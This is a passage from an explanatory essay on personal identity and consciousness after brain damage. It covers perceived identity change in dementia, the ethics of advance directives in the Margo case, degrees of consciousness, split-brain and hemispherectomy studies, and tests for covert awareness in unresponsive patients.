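| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
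| Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How impaired is daily functioning? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

All three diseases disrupted daily life to a similar extent, so severity of disability does not explain why relatives saw more change in identity in one disease than another.

The volunteers also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and on 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity and humour. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the answers about identity. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, meaning that if one patient's moral change was a standard deviation greater than another's and they were otherwise alike, the model predicted a perceived change in identity 0.73 standard deviations greater. The coefficient was 0.15 for trouble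 with language and close to zero for memory loss and for change in non-moral traits.

The finding about memory is less secure for Alzheimer's disease. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed those patients separately, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, about half that of moral change. This was not statistically significant, but 114 patients are too few to conclude that memory makes no difference. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* gives some support to the view that memory's role is small. It found no correlation between memory problems and how far spouses felt their relationship had continued.

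Each patient's ratings all came from one volunteer, which may exaggerate the importance of morality. A woman who feels estranged from her husband may describe him as both less kind and less himself. Strohminger and Nichols found that a model in which lost identity damages the relationship fit the data better than one in which the damaged relationship came first, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish the order.

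The study measures how other people see the patient, not whether the patient feels like a different person. K.R.'s case shows that the two can differ greatly. Relatives may also use the word "same" loosely. *The moral self and moral duties* acknowledges that it is hard to separate judgments about whether someone is the same person from judgments about how much they have changed. A wife can say that her husband is a stranger and still believe that he is the man she married, which is why the change upsets her.

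### Is a patient with dementia the same person?

The question has practical consequences when a patient has left instructions about medical care. The best-known example is Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when her mind was sound, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose Margo now has pneumonia, which antibiotic tablets would probably cure. She enjoys her days and has never said she wants to die.

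If Margo is not the woman who signed the directive, it has no more authority over her than a stranger's would. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) recognised that his view depends on the two being the same person, and that many theories of identity cast doubt on this.

John Locke based identity on memory. On a simple version of his theory, D.B. would not be the man who had lived the first 78 years of his life. Derek Parfit's version is less demanding. It counts intentions, beliefs and traits as well as memories, and requires only a chain in which enough of them carry over from each day to the next. Margo may have little in common with the woman who signed the directive, but she probably lost only a little each day. The chain would break only if she reached a stage at which hardly anything carried over.

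Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that a person continues to exist as long as enough of the brain areas that produce their consciousness survive and can still produce it. Their memories and behaviour do not affect whether they are the same person. On this view, K.R. and Margo are the same people as before, and so is a man with frontotemporal dementia whose wife no longer recognises his character. If Margo's disease eventually destroyed her capacity for consciousness, she would cease to exist even if her body remained alive.

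Researchers disagree about which areas those are, as the debate over the frontal lobes shows, but this hardly matters for Margo, because she is conscious and the disease has damaged her brain gradually without replacing it. McMahan's theory also explains why someone in the early stages might reasonably fear pain in the late stages, because the pain would be their own.

### Should the doctors treat Margo?

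Dworkin would say the doctors should respect the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* illustrates experiential interests with someone who plays golf only for pleasure and loses nothing important by giving it up. Raising one's children well is a critical interest, because failing at it makes a parent's life worse even if the parent never finds out.

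According to Dworkin, Margo can no longer form critical interests because she has no sense of her life as a whole, but the interests she formed earlier still apply to her. If she thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it, antibiotics would make her life worse, however much she enjoyed the extra years. Treating her would also violate her autonomy. Dworkin accepts that there might be other reasons to treat her but, according to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he considers it crueller to ignore her directive than to follow it. The article also points out that he describes Margo's cheerfulness but leaves out the confusion and fear that may have come before it.

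McMahan distinguishes whether a future person will be me from how much reason I have, for my own sake, to care about that person's future. The second depends partly on how strongly that person and I are connected psychologically. Margo has few plans and keeps few memories, so she is only weakly connected to her own future and loses less by dying than most people would. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* says that McMahan, like Dworkin, gives her earlier values priority over any conflicting wishes she has now. However, the woman who signed the directive is also only weakly connected to Margo, so by the same reasoning she should have less of a stake in what happens to Margo.

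Rebecca Dresser would give Margo the antibiotics. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Margo will die without the tablets, and she has no complaint about her life. In setting out this kind of view, *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a passage that goes further, calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

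Under Dresser's view, people lose some control over how their lives end. A woman who dreads late dementia cannot be sure that anyone will follow her instructions if she turns out to be happy once she has it. But Dresser's view does not always favor treatment. If Margo were in pain and frightened by every nurse who approached her, concern for her present interests could support withholding the antibiotics, even without a directive.

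Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that people with dementia can still have critical interests. They may still value things, which is different from merely wanting them. Someone who values being helpful thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and may feel ashamed when she lets people down, whereas someone who only wants a biscuit doesn't mind if the wish goes away. Jaworska thinks a person can value things without a conception of her life as a whole, as Oxford University Press's discussion questions on the article point out.

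Jaworska's answer for Margo therefore depends on whether Margo can still value anything. If Margo values helping another resident every morning and wants to go on doing it, she has a critical interest in living, and the doctors should treat her. If she can enjoy her food and the sunshine but no longer values anything, Jaworska's argument does not apply to her, and the choice is between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

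K.R. suggests it may be difficult to find out what such a patient values now. If doctors ask Margo what matters to her, she may answer as she would have before she became ill. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient of this kind, who still cares deeply about certain things but no longer forms new values. If Margo says she has always hated depending on people, she may be expressing a value she still holds or repeating an old description of herself. How she reacts when someone helps her dress would be better evidence. If she accepts the help cheerfully every morning, that is a reason to doubt that dependence still troubles her, and to give her the antibiotics.

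## Does consciousness shrink, dim, divide or stop?

According to McMahan's theory, Margo survives as long as her brain can produce consciousness. A failing brain might lose this capacity by producing fewer or fainter experiences, splitting them into separate streams, or suddenly producing none.

### Four patterns of loss

Consciousness shrinks if some of its contents disappear and the rest stay as they were. A patient would fail one group of tests and do as well as before on the others. Nico's loss of half his visual field fits this pattern.

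If consciousness dims, its contents remain but become weaker or less detailed. A patient would need brighter or longer stimuli, and might sense that something was there without knowing what it was. Some of the people Kronemer and colleagues tested described their blind field this way.

Consciousness divides if experiences that used to occur together end up in separate streams. A patient might pick out an object with one hand while saying they saw nothing, as people sometimes do after surgeons cut their corpus callosum.

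When consciousness stops, the person has no experience. Patients would stop responding and, if they recovered, would have nothing to report about the missing time. Small lesions in the brainstem can stop consciousness. So can damage no bigger than a sugar cube if it destroys certain cell groups near the middle of the thalamus on both sides, the neuroscientist Koch writes in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*.

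It can be hard to tell which pattern a patient shows. C.W., the man with neglect, may have had only a faint experience of the faces he missed, or none. Someone with dementia may spend years losing particular contents of consciousness before the remaining ones dim, if they ever do.

### Less conscious, or conscious of less?

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) imagine a man named Marcel who tastes a cake, feels warm tea in his mouth and remembers his childhood, all at the same time. If he lost the taste and the warmth, he would have one of the three experiences left. He would still be conscious, though of fewer things, so it would be wrong to call him one-third conscious.

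Nico is likewise aware of fewer things than other children, but there is no sign that his consciousness is dimmer. The same may be true of a woman with late dementia whose toothache hurts as much as ever.

Some philosophers think that, strictly speaking, one conscious person cannot be less conscious than another. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) that phenomenal consciousness is all or nothing. He accepts that people can be half awake, and can half make out a shape in the mist, but argues that it is definitely like something to be half awake. On this view, dimming changes what a patient experiences, from a clear shape to a vague one, without making the patient less conscious.

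Consciousness could still come in degrees even though everyone either has experience or lacks it. A bank account either has money in it or is empty, but some accounts hold more than others. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue, against some critics, that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are "more conscious" than others.

It is harder to say what such a comparison would measure. Conscious people differ in alertness, memory and the number of things they notice, but none of these has to be a measure of consciousness itself, just as one woman can be further along in her pregnancy than another without being more pregnant. *Degrees of Consciousness* (Lee, 2023) analyses what would make a quantity count as degrees of consciousness, and concludes that whether there are such degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, but that most theories imply there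 are.

Integrated information theory identifies the quantity of experience with Φ. If losing half the visual field lowered Φ, Nico would be less conscious overall, in addition to being conscious of fewer things. Under global workspace theory, information might be more or less conscious depending on how many of the brain's systems can use it. So two theories can agree about everything a patient sees and does but disagree about whether the patient is less conscious than before.

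### One scale or several

Doctors often rank coma, the vegetative state, the minimally conscious state and normal wakefulness on a single scale. In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that this is a mistake, because a person's overall state can vary along several dimensions, including which kinds of content can become conscious and how far the person can use that content for attention, memory, reasoning and action.

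These dimensions need not rise and fall together. Suppose we could give a dreaming woman 8 for the richness of her experience and 2 for control over her thoughts and actions, and a lightly sedated man 4 for richness and 5 for control. We can't say who is more conscious without deciding how much each dimension counts, and no fact about their brains seems to determine that.

Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* quotes Hohwy as saying that "You're always either conscious or not conscious", and that the remaining question is how much you are conscious of. Asking whether a patient with a severe brain injury is aware of her family's voices or only of meaningless noise may be more useful than asking how conscious she is. A single score such as PCI can help to show whether someone is conscious, but not what they are conscious of.

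One patient can still reasonably be called more conscious than another if she is ahead on every dimension. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's objection applies to the many pairs in which neither person is ahead on every dimension, such as a person with severe dementia who still feels pain sharply and a person who dreams vividly but feels no pain.

### When neurons die gradually

Alzheimer's disease destroys neurons over many years, but experience may not fade as slowly, because a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. In a very large model network where neurons are connected at random, with four connections each on average, about 98% of the neurons belong to one big cluster, in which every neuron can reach every other, directly or through other neurons. If half the neurons die at random, about 80% of the survivors still belong to a big cluster. If 70% die, only about 31% do. By the time 75% have died,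 the network has broken up into small fragments.

Real neurons have thousands of connections, so these figures don't apply to a brain. But if consciousness requires a large connected system, the steady loss of neurons might make little difference for years and then end consciousness quickly. If consciousness depends on how many neurons of a certain kind are working, it might decline at roughly the rate those neurons die. *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness* (Lopez Lopez, 2024) treats whether consciousness arises gradually or suddenly as an open question.

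Even a quick collapse could have stages in between. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider a system that changes by tiny steps, such as an embryo without a brain that becomes a newborn child. There are four possibilities: it is conscious all along, it is never conscious, it becomes conscious at one exact moment, or it goes through a period when it is neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. The same possibilities apply in reverse to a dying brain.

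Schwitzgebel and Nelson favour the last possibility. Like Chalmers, they find it hard to believe that a tiny physical change could make all the difference. Even seemingly sudden changes, such as water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, have intermediate stages when examined closely enough.

The main objection is that nobody can imagine being halfway between having experience and having none. On this view, however faint Marcel's memory of childhood becomes, he either still has some experience of it or has none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that asking us to imagine the halfway state is contradictory, because we would have to imagine exactly what it is like to be in a state when there is no definite fact about whether being in it is like anything. Our failure to imagine it is therefore no evidence that it is impossible.

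If consciousness can have borderline cases, they are different from dim consciousness. A person who faintly sees a shape is definitely conscious. Someone in the last weeks of dementia might instead reach a stage at which there is no definite answer to whether she is conscious, so no better test could find one. This has not been established, and most people who seem to be borderline cases are probably just difficult to examine.

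### The classic split-brain experiments

In the early 1940s surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The patients recovered, behaved normally, kept the same IQ and said that the world looked the same as before. As Koch points out, we might expect a patient's consciousness to shrink to one half of the visual field after this surgery.

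In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues found out what had changed by giving information to one hemisphere at a time. A picture flashed to the left of where the patient was looking reached only the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. Patients could not name the picture, but they could pick out the matching object from a tray with their left hand. Similarly, they could name a key by touch alone when it was in their right hand, but not when it was in their left.

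In a filmed demonstration, a patient known as Joe was shown the word "toad" on the left and "stool" on the right. His left hand drew a toad. He said he had seen "stool", and his left hand then drew a three-legged stool. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, suggests that the right hemisphere had heard the left one say "stool". If Joe had seen both words together, we would expect him to draw a toadstool, but he never did.

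Koch describes a more dramatic conflict, which occurred when the neurologist Victor Mark interviewed a patient and asked how many seizures she'd had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on her right hand and one on her left. She said that her left hand often did things by itself, and eventually she burst into tears.

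Koch concludes that such patients have two conscious minds. In 1971, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that it would be arbitrary to deny that the right hemisphere's activity is conscious merely because the left hemisphere is working beside it. If someone lost the whole left hemisphere and could no longer speak, he reasoned, we would not think the person who remained was an automaton. Unlike Koch, Nagel thought that these patients may not have any whole number of minds.

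### Two perceptions, one person?

In 2017 Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. The patients could report that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in the visual field, and they did so about equally well aloud, with the left hand or with the right. This challenged the usual account, which predicts that such patients can name only things on the right and that their left hand responds only to things on the left. They still could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left a single conscious person.

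Lukas Volz and colleagues replied in 2018 that two separate streams could produce the same results. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. One hemisphere can also cue the other, for example by moving the eyes or head slightly, just as Joe's right hemisphere learned about the stool from his speech. Some information may also cross through the midbrain, which the operation leaves intact. A small cue is enough to convey a simple fact such as "something on the left", but comparing two shapes would require much more information.

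De Haan, Pinto, Volz and others then published a joint review in 2020. They agreed that cutting the corpus callosum disrupts much of the exchange between the hemispheres but leaves some functions unified, including much of the control of action. They also agreed that the evidence could not settle whether the patients have one stream of consciousness or two, and that the answer might lie in between.

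*Hemispheric disparity theory* describes the puzzle as a conflict between three claims: each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, a split brain produces two separate experiences, and patients' observed and reported experience is largely unified. But the last two claims can both be true, in which case the first is false. In daily life both hemispheres hear the same conversation and share a body, and eye movements let both see the same things. Two streams of experience could therefore cooperate so well that nobody noticed there were two, and only the one that can speak would describe itself.

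A patient may also have something between one stream of consciousness and two. Suppose a patient sees a word on the right, sees a picture on the left and feels afraid. The fear might be experienced together with the word and also with the picture, although the word and the picture are not experienced together. Philosophers call this partial unity. Our inability to imagine what it would be like is a poor reason to reject it, because anyone who tries to imagine it is putting all three experiences into a single mind, which partial unity rules out. The shared brainstem makes partial unity plausible for split-brain patients, though no experiment has shown that it occurs.

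### Sparing a few fibres

Two studies from 2025 examined how much of the corpus callosum a surgeon must cut before signs of division appear. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left only part of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum, to avoid complications. The researchers compared BT with three patients who had complete cuts, using tests of vision, touch, spatial ability and language that confined information to one hemisphere. BT performed about as well as people with an intact brain, although he should have failed some of the tests according to standard maps, which assign different functions to different sections of the corpus callosum.

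*Full inter-hemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) found a similar result in brain scans. In patients with partial cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated. According to an abstract from a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting, less than a centimetre of intact splenium was enough to keep it coordinated.

These findings conflict with older reports of patients who kept about a third of the splenium and could transfer visual information between the hemispheres, but not touch or other kinds of information. The difference may depend on which fibres survived or how long the brain had to find new uses for them. BT is one man, and he might have adapted unusually well.

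If BT's case is typical, division resembles the collapse of the random network. A surgeon could cut most of the fibres with no obvious effect on unity, and cutting the last few would cause nearly all of the loss. That doesn't tell us whether one stream of consciousness becomes two at an exact moment. BT's case shows that a small bundle of fibres can carry enough information for normal performance, but not what happens in a brain with half that bundle.

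Brain scans also need careful interpretation, because two hemispheres may respond alike to the same sights and sounds without sharing a mind. According to another Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, a complete cut removes most of the coordination between the hemispheres, but some networks for sensation and movement seem to remain linked even in patients whose behaviour shows disconnection. The researchers scanned eight patients while they watched a film, to test whether shared sights and sounds could make the hemispheres look connected.

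### Blackmon's argument for many minds

James Blackmon thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to split brains and not enough to people who lose a hemisphere. After a complete split, the two hemispheres can still influence each other, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for what the patient does. After a hemispherectomy, only one is left. Blackmon argues that this hemisphere must already have had a mind of its own before the operation:

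1. Some people experience having a hemisphere detached.
2. To do so, they must first experience interacting with that hemisphere and later experience life without the interaction.
3. The earlier experience depends on the internal physical properties of a part of the brain that will survive, namely the other hemisphere or some part of it.
4. So the other hemisphere, or some part of it, was already having experiences before the operation.

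The first two premises don't require anyone to notice the moment of detachment. A man can experience losing his wallet by having it and later finding himself without it. Patients also don't have to recognise what they have lost. The same argument applies to the Wada test, in which many patients do not realise that half of their body is paralysed.

The third premise rules out the whole brain as the thing that experiences the interaction. According to Blackmon, something that includes the hemisphere to be removed doesn't interact with that hemisphere in the relevant sense and won't survive to miss it. The experience must therefore belong to the remaining hemisphere. Since surgeons could have removed either hemisphere, Blackmon concludes that an ordinary person has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain.

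The operation is the most striking case, but the same reasoning applies to smaller losses. A person stays conscious after a small stroke, so the part of the brain that would survive the stroke must already be conscious. The same is true when a single neuron dies, so one mind depends on all of your brain except neuron 1, another on all of it except neuron 2, and so on. Leaving out one of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time gives 86 billion overlapping minds, and leaving out two at a time gives about 3.7 × 10²¹ more. The series ends only when too little brain remains to support a mind, and nobody knows how little that is.

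The argument is weakest where it infers from the patient's memory of having two hemispheres that an earlier experience belonged to the surviving hemisphere alone. People in a country that has lost a province may remember when it was larger, but their memory doesn't show that the remaining territory was already a separate country. The whole brain may have had the earlier experience, and the surviving hemisphere may have kept a record of it.

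Blackmon could make the argument without relying on memory. Just after the other hemisphere stops working, the surviving one is conscious, and its internal state is almost the same as it was just before. If experience depends only on what happens inside a thing, the surviving hemisphere must also have been conscious just before. This version relies almost entirely on that assumption about experience.

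### Objections to the many minds

Nagel had already considered the idea that everyone has two minds and warned that "the trouble will not end there". Surgeons could in principle separate vision, speech and hearing within one hemisphere too, so the number of minds would become arbitrary. Blackmon replies that this only shows we don't know how much brain a mind requires. That is fair, but the number matters less when the minds overlap. If removing one neuron changes nothing that anyone could notice, it is unclear what we add by saying that there are billions of minds instead of one.

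The philosopher Peter Unger found the idea of billions of experiencing subjects in one head "incredible", "absurd" and "disturbing". Blackmon points out that Unger is objecting to the conclusion without identifying a false premise. But a conclusion that is hard enough to believe is a reason to doubt the premises, so someone who is more confident of having one mind than of Blackmon's third premise can reasonably reject that premise.

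That premise relies on a supervenience thesis, the thesis that two things with exactly the same internal physical properties have exactly the same experiences. Dualists who believe that a non-physical mind interacts with the brain reject it, as do philosophers who think that experience depends partly on a person's relations to the outside world. Blackmon accepts that the argument does not work for them, but asks dualists whether, if surgeons completely separated two healthy hemispheres, the single mind would go with one, both or neither.

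Another objection is that the mind belongs to the brainstem, which survives the operation whichever hemisphere the patient loses. Blackmon answers that everything the cortex does would then be unconscious, including planning and self-control. The brainstem also has parts, so the argument about losing single neurons would apply to it.

A more moderate way to reject the supervenience thesis is to hold that consciousness is a maximal property, as the philosopher Theodore Sider argued in 2003. This means that large parts of a conscious thing are not themselves conscious things. Being a house is similar. A house that lost one brick would still be a house, but while the brick is in place, the rest of the house is not a second house. Whether something counts as a house depends partly on whether it belongs to a larger house, and the same may be true of a mind.

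Integrated information theory includes a rule of this kind. Among overlapping systems, only the most integrated one is conscious. In a healthy brain, that system would include parts of both hemispheres, so neither would have a separate mind. If surgeons cut enough fibres, each hemisphere could become more integrated than the two together, and there would be two minds instead of one. Grasso and colleagues say that this can happen in split-brain patients, and Koch has presented patients with partial and complete cuts as evidence for the rule. These cases do fit the rule, but a theory that explains unity by the exchange of information could also account for BT's normal performance.

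The rule avoids the billions of minds, but it makes a hemisphere's status depend on its neighbour. When the drug enters one hemisphere during a Wada test, the other becomes a conscious system in its own right, even if hardly anything has yet changed inside it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also object that the theory draws implausibly sharp lines, because a tiny change in wiring can change the number of minds. Still, many people will find this dependence on a neighbour easier to accept than the idea that they share their head with billions of other minds.

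### What surgeons would owe to the lost hemisphere

If Blackmon is right, a hemispherectomy may kill a conscious being that most people would recognise as a person if its hemisphere were the only one in the skull. That being may even have helped the patient decide to have the operation. Blackmon does not conclude that surgeons should stop operating, since they remove badly diseased tissue and the patient can benefit enormously, but the decision would involve sacrificing one conscious being for another.

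This reasoning is hard to apply consistently to billions of overlapping minds. If each one counted separately, every headache would be a catastrophe because billions of minds would suffer it, and the death of one neuron would matter for every mind that includes it. It makes more sense to count an experience once, however many overlapping systems could be said to have it. The risk to the lost hemisphere would then depend on what it experiences apart from the rest of the brain.

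Surgeons normally remove a hemisphere while the patient is under general anaesthesia, so the tissue should die without waking, but a disconnected hemisphere goes on living. Blackmon compares its possible situation to permanent solitary confinement, without sight, sound or any means of complaint. Because a disconnected hemisphere no longer belongs to a larger system, it could become conscious in its own right even under the rule that only one of several overlapping systems is conscious. The sleep-like slow waves in isolated hemispheres make that less likely. If researchers found good evidence of suffering there, surgeons would have a reason to remove or silence the hemisphere, but they would have to weigh that against the extra complications of removal for the patient who can speak.

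## What an outside observer can know

Nobody can ask a disconnected hemisphere whether it is suffering. Patients who are awake but unresponsive after a severe brain injury also cannot report what they experience, so doctors have to judge from their behaviour and brain activity. Both kinds of evidence can make a patient seem more or less aware than they really are.

### Awareness without behaviour

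In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman who was still in a vegetative state several months after a traffic accident. They put her in a functional MRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. When she heard the tennis instruction, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The house instruction activated areas that people use to navigate. Her brain activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers.

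Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered these patterns automatically. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) argues that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in language areas. The woman's activity occurred in areas involved in the imagery and lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until she was told to rest. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being asked to imagine it, and they found no such activity. One volunteer is a very small control group, but it is hard to see why a reflex would continue until someone said to rest.

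The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache objected that the woman had never reported an experience. Block answered that imagining something on request is an intentional act and as good a sign of consciousness as an outward action, though either can mislead. If she had squeezed a doctor's hand when asked, nobody would have insisted that she also describe how it felt.

A brain response to speech is weaker evidence of consciousness than following instructions. Nield (2026), in *A Small Part of Your Brain May Still Be Listening Under Anesthesia*, reports that cells in the hippocampus can process language under general anaesthesia. Researchers therefore look for patients who follow instructions. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts patients whose brains only process language in a separate category.

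In *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues found 25 names for the condition of patients who follow commands only in their brain activity. Most of the experts they surveyed preferred "covert awareness". They also describe a 2010 study in which five of 54 patients succeeded at Owen's tasks, including two whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. One patient answered yes-or-no questions about his life by using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no, but very few patients have done this since.

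### How common is covert awareness?

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. At the bedside, 241 followed no spoken commands. Researchers gave these patients tasks such as imagining playing tennis or trying to open and close a hand, while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. In 60 of the 241 (25%), brain activity showed a response to the tasks.

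Of the 241 patients, 101 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, so this 25% is not a rate for the vegetative state, though people often use it as one. Among the 140 who appeared to be unconscious, 28 (20%) responded. The rate also varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and many of the patients had survived for months and had access to a specialised research hospital. So neither the 25% nor the 20% is a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general.

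The same study shows how often these tests miss awareness. Another 112 patients did follow commands at the bedside, yet 69 of them (62%) failed the brain test. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, and the alertness of people with brain injuries comes and goes. In *Can she hear me?*, Alice Hawkins (2026) mentions a patient who failed such a test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

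Agreement between functional MRI and EEG about which patients responded was barely better than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have changed between tests, or that the two methods measure different abilities. False positives could also cause disagreement. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (2026), Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues tested how often false positives occur by analysing EEG recordings from patients who had received no instructions as if instructions had been given.

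Seven of the ten published methods they tried gave positive results for 0% to 6.9% of these patients, and the other three for 14% to 23%. One of those three compares the strength of brain waves during a task and during rest. It treated several measurements from the same command as independent, which made chance differences look significant. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, its false positives in a new group of patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%. Repeating a test can also produce more false positives. With another method, 14% of patients had a positive result after one run, but 63% had at least one after seven.

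Gorenshtein and colleagues wrote their own versions of most of these methods, and they do not claim that the patients in the original studies were unaware. But Bodien and colleagues also compared the strength of brain waves in some of their patients, so a few of the 60 may be false positives, even though they chose strict criteria to avoid this.

A patient who can keep controlling something provides better evidence. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes a system that Jan Claassen's team built. The patient hears a beeping tone, and a recorded voice asks them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A computer adjusts the tone based on the patient's EEG as they try. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), about a third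 of 41 unresponsive patients learned to control the tone within days of their injury, including all those who had passed a separate test for covert awareness. The agreement between the tests is encouraging, though they could share some errors if both depend on similar EEG signals.

Patients' later outcomes also help to validate the tests. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Claassen's team in which 41% of patients with covert awareness could look after themselves within a year, compared with 10% of the others. A positive test evidently reveals something important about the brain, but a less damaged brain might be more likely both to pass the test and to recover, even if the patient was unconscious at the time. McDonough also describes a man who recovered and vividly remembered conversations from when nobody realised he was aware.

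### Children born with almost no cortex

Observers can also overestimate a patient's awareness from their behaviour. The hardest cases are children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be, often because of a stroke before birth. According to Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?*, these children have little brain tissue other than a brainstem and a cerebellum. Most die within a year, but some live for decades.

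Björn Merker, who believes that the upper brainstem produces experiences of its own, joined five families on a week's holiday in Florida. The families had children aged one to five who were missing roughly 80% of their brains, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes how such children laugh, and how they cry and arch their backs when something upsets them. A familiar adult can play with them until their smiles turn into giggles and then into great excitement.

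D. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier described four children, aged 5 to 17, in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). These children had little or no cortex, but they could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred certain music and learned to associate one thing with another. A person in a vegetative state should not be able to do any of this.

Small pieces of cortex often survive in hydranencephaly, and they might explain some of these abilities. Merker points out that the surviving pieces are often in the visual areas, yet the children usually hear better than they see. If these pieces were responsible, we would expect the opposite. This is a good argument about sight and hearing, but it does not show that the pieces contribute nothing to the children's emotions.

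The behaviour may also be reflexive. Adults in a vegetative state sometimes grimace or cry, and many doctors attribute this to reflexes below the cortex. A reflex could explain a smile, but not why a child smiles at her mother and ignores a stranger, because she must have learned to tell them apart. But people can also learn and tell things apart without awareness, as blindsight seems to show. So the children's preferences make consciousness more likely but do not prove it.

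Merker proposes that the upper brainstem combines information about what is nearby, what the animal needs and what it could do next. He thinks this is enough for a simple form of experience, without language or reflection. His critics can accept that the brainstem does this but deny that it involves any feeling. Block interprets the children as having the general background that experience requires but little or no specific content. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a child enjoys a particular song, because enjoyment is itself a content of consciousness.

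Even if the children are conscious, adults who lose their cortex may not be. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that the children's brainstem and thalamus had developed unusual abilities because the cortex was missing from the start. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play. This supports Merker's view of the brainstem, but the rats' brains may also have reorganised early.

*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes looking at the children's sleep. People often dream in REM sleep, so a difference between REM and non-REM sleep in these children might be evidence of experience. But the main circuits that produce REM sleep are in the brainstem. In the 1960s Michel Jouvet found that cats still had a form of REM sleep after he cut the brain above the pons. So we would expect the children to have REM sleep whether or not they are conscious.

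Shewmon and colleagues also warned that calling these children vegetative could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors tell parents that a child will never be aware of them, the parents may play with her less, and she may then never learn to recognise them.

### The people behind a brain marker

Researchers calibrate a marker of consciousness in people who can say whether they were conscious, such as volunteers who wake from sleep or anaesthesia. They then apply it to people who cannot report this. This approach assumes that the marker means the same thing in a damaged brain as in a healthy one.

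The assumption is most doubtful when the damage affects whatever the marker measures. The perturbational complexity index and the spectral exponent both depend on activity in the cortex. A child with almost no cortex would have a low complexity score, or none at all, whether or not Merker is right. Counting the score as evidence against her consciousness would mean assuming that consciousness requires cortex.

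Several markers together give better evidence of consciousness than one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In *Covert consciousness*, Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues mention complex responses to a magnetic or electrical pulse, highly varied EEG responses and deliberate changes in brain activity. Researchers have interpreted all three, to varying degrees, as evidence of consciousness. Deliberate changes in brain activity that follow an instruction are the clearest evidence of the three, but this test also demands the most of the patient. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* calls such signs "indicators" rather than "criteria" because a criterion suggests a clear threshold.

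### Block's methodological puzzle

Suppose researchers find a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever healthy people confidently report seeing a face. They then find the same pattern in someone who denies seeing one, as researchers nearly did with G.K. They might conclude that this person experienced the face without knowing it. But the healthy people could report the face only because the systems that make information available for report were also working, and those systems may be part of what produces the experience.

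The researchers therefore seem unable to interpret the evidence until they know whether access is part of experience, which is what they are trying to find out. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. He contrasts it with the study of water. Chemists can draw conclusions about water too far away to observe, because nobody thinks our ability to observe water is part of what water is. We cannot assume that access is likewise separate from experience.

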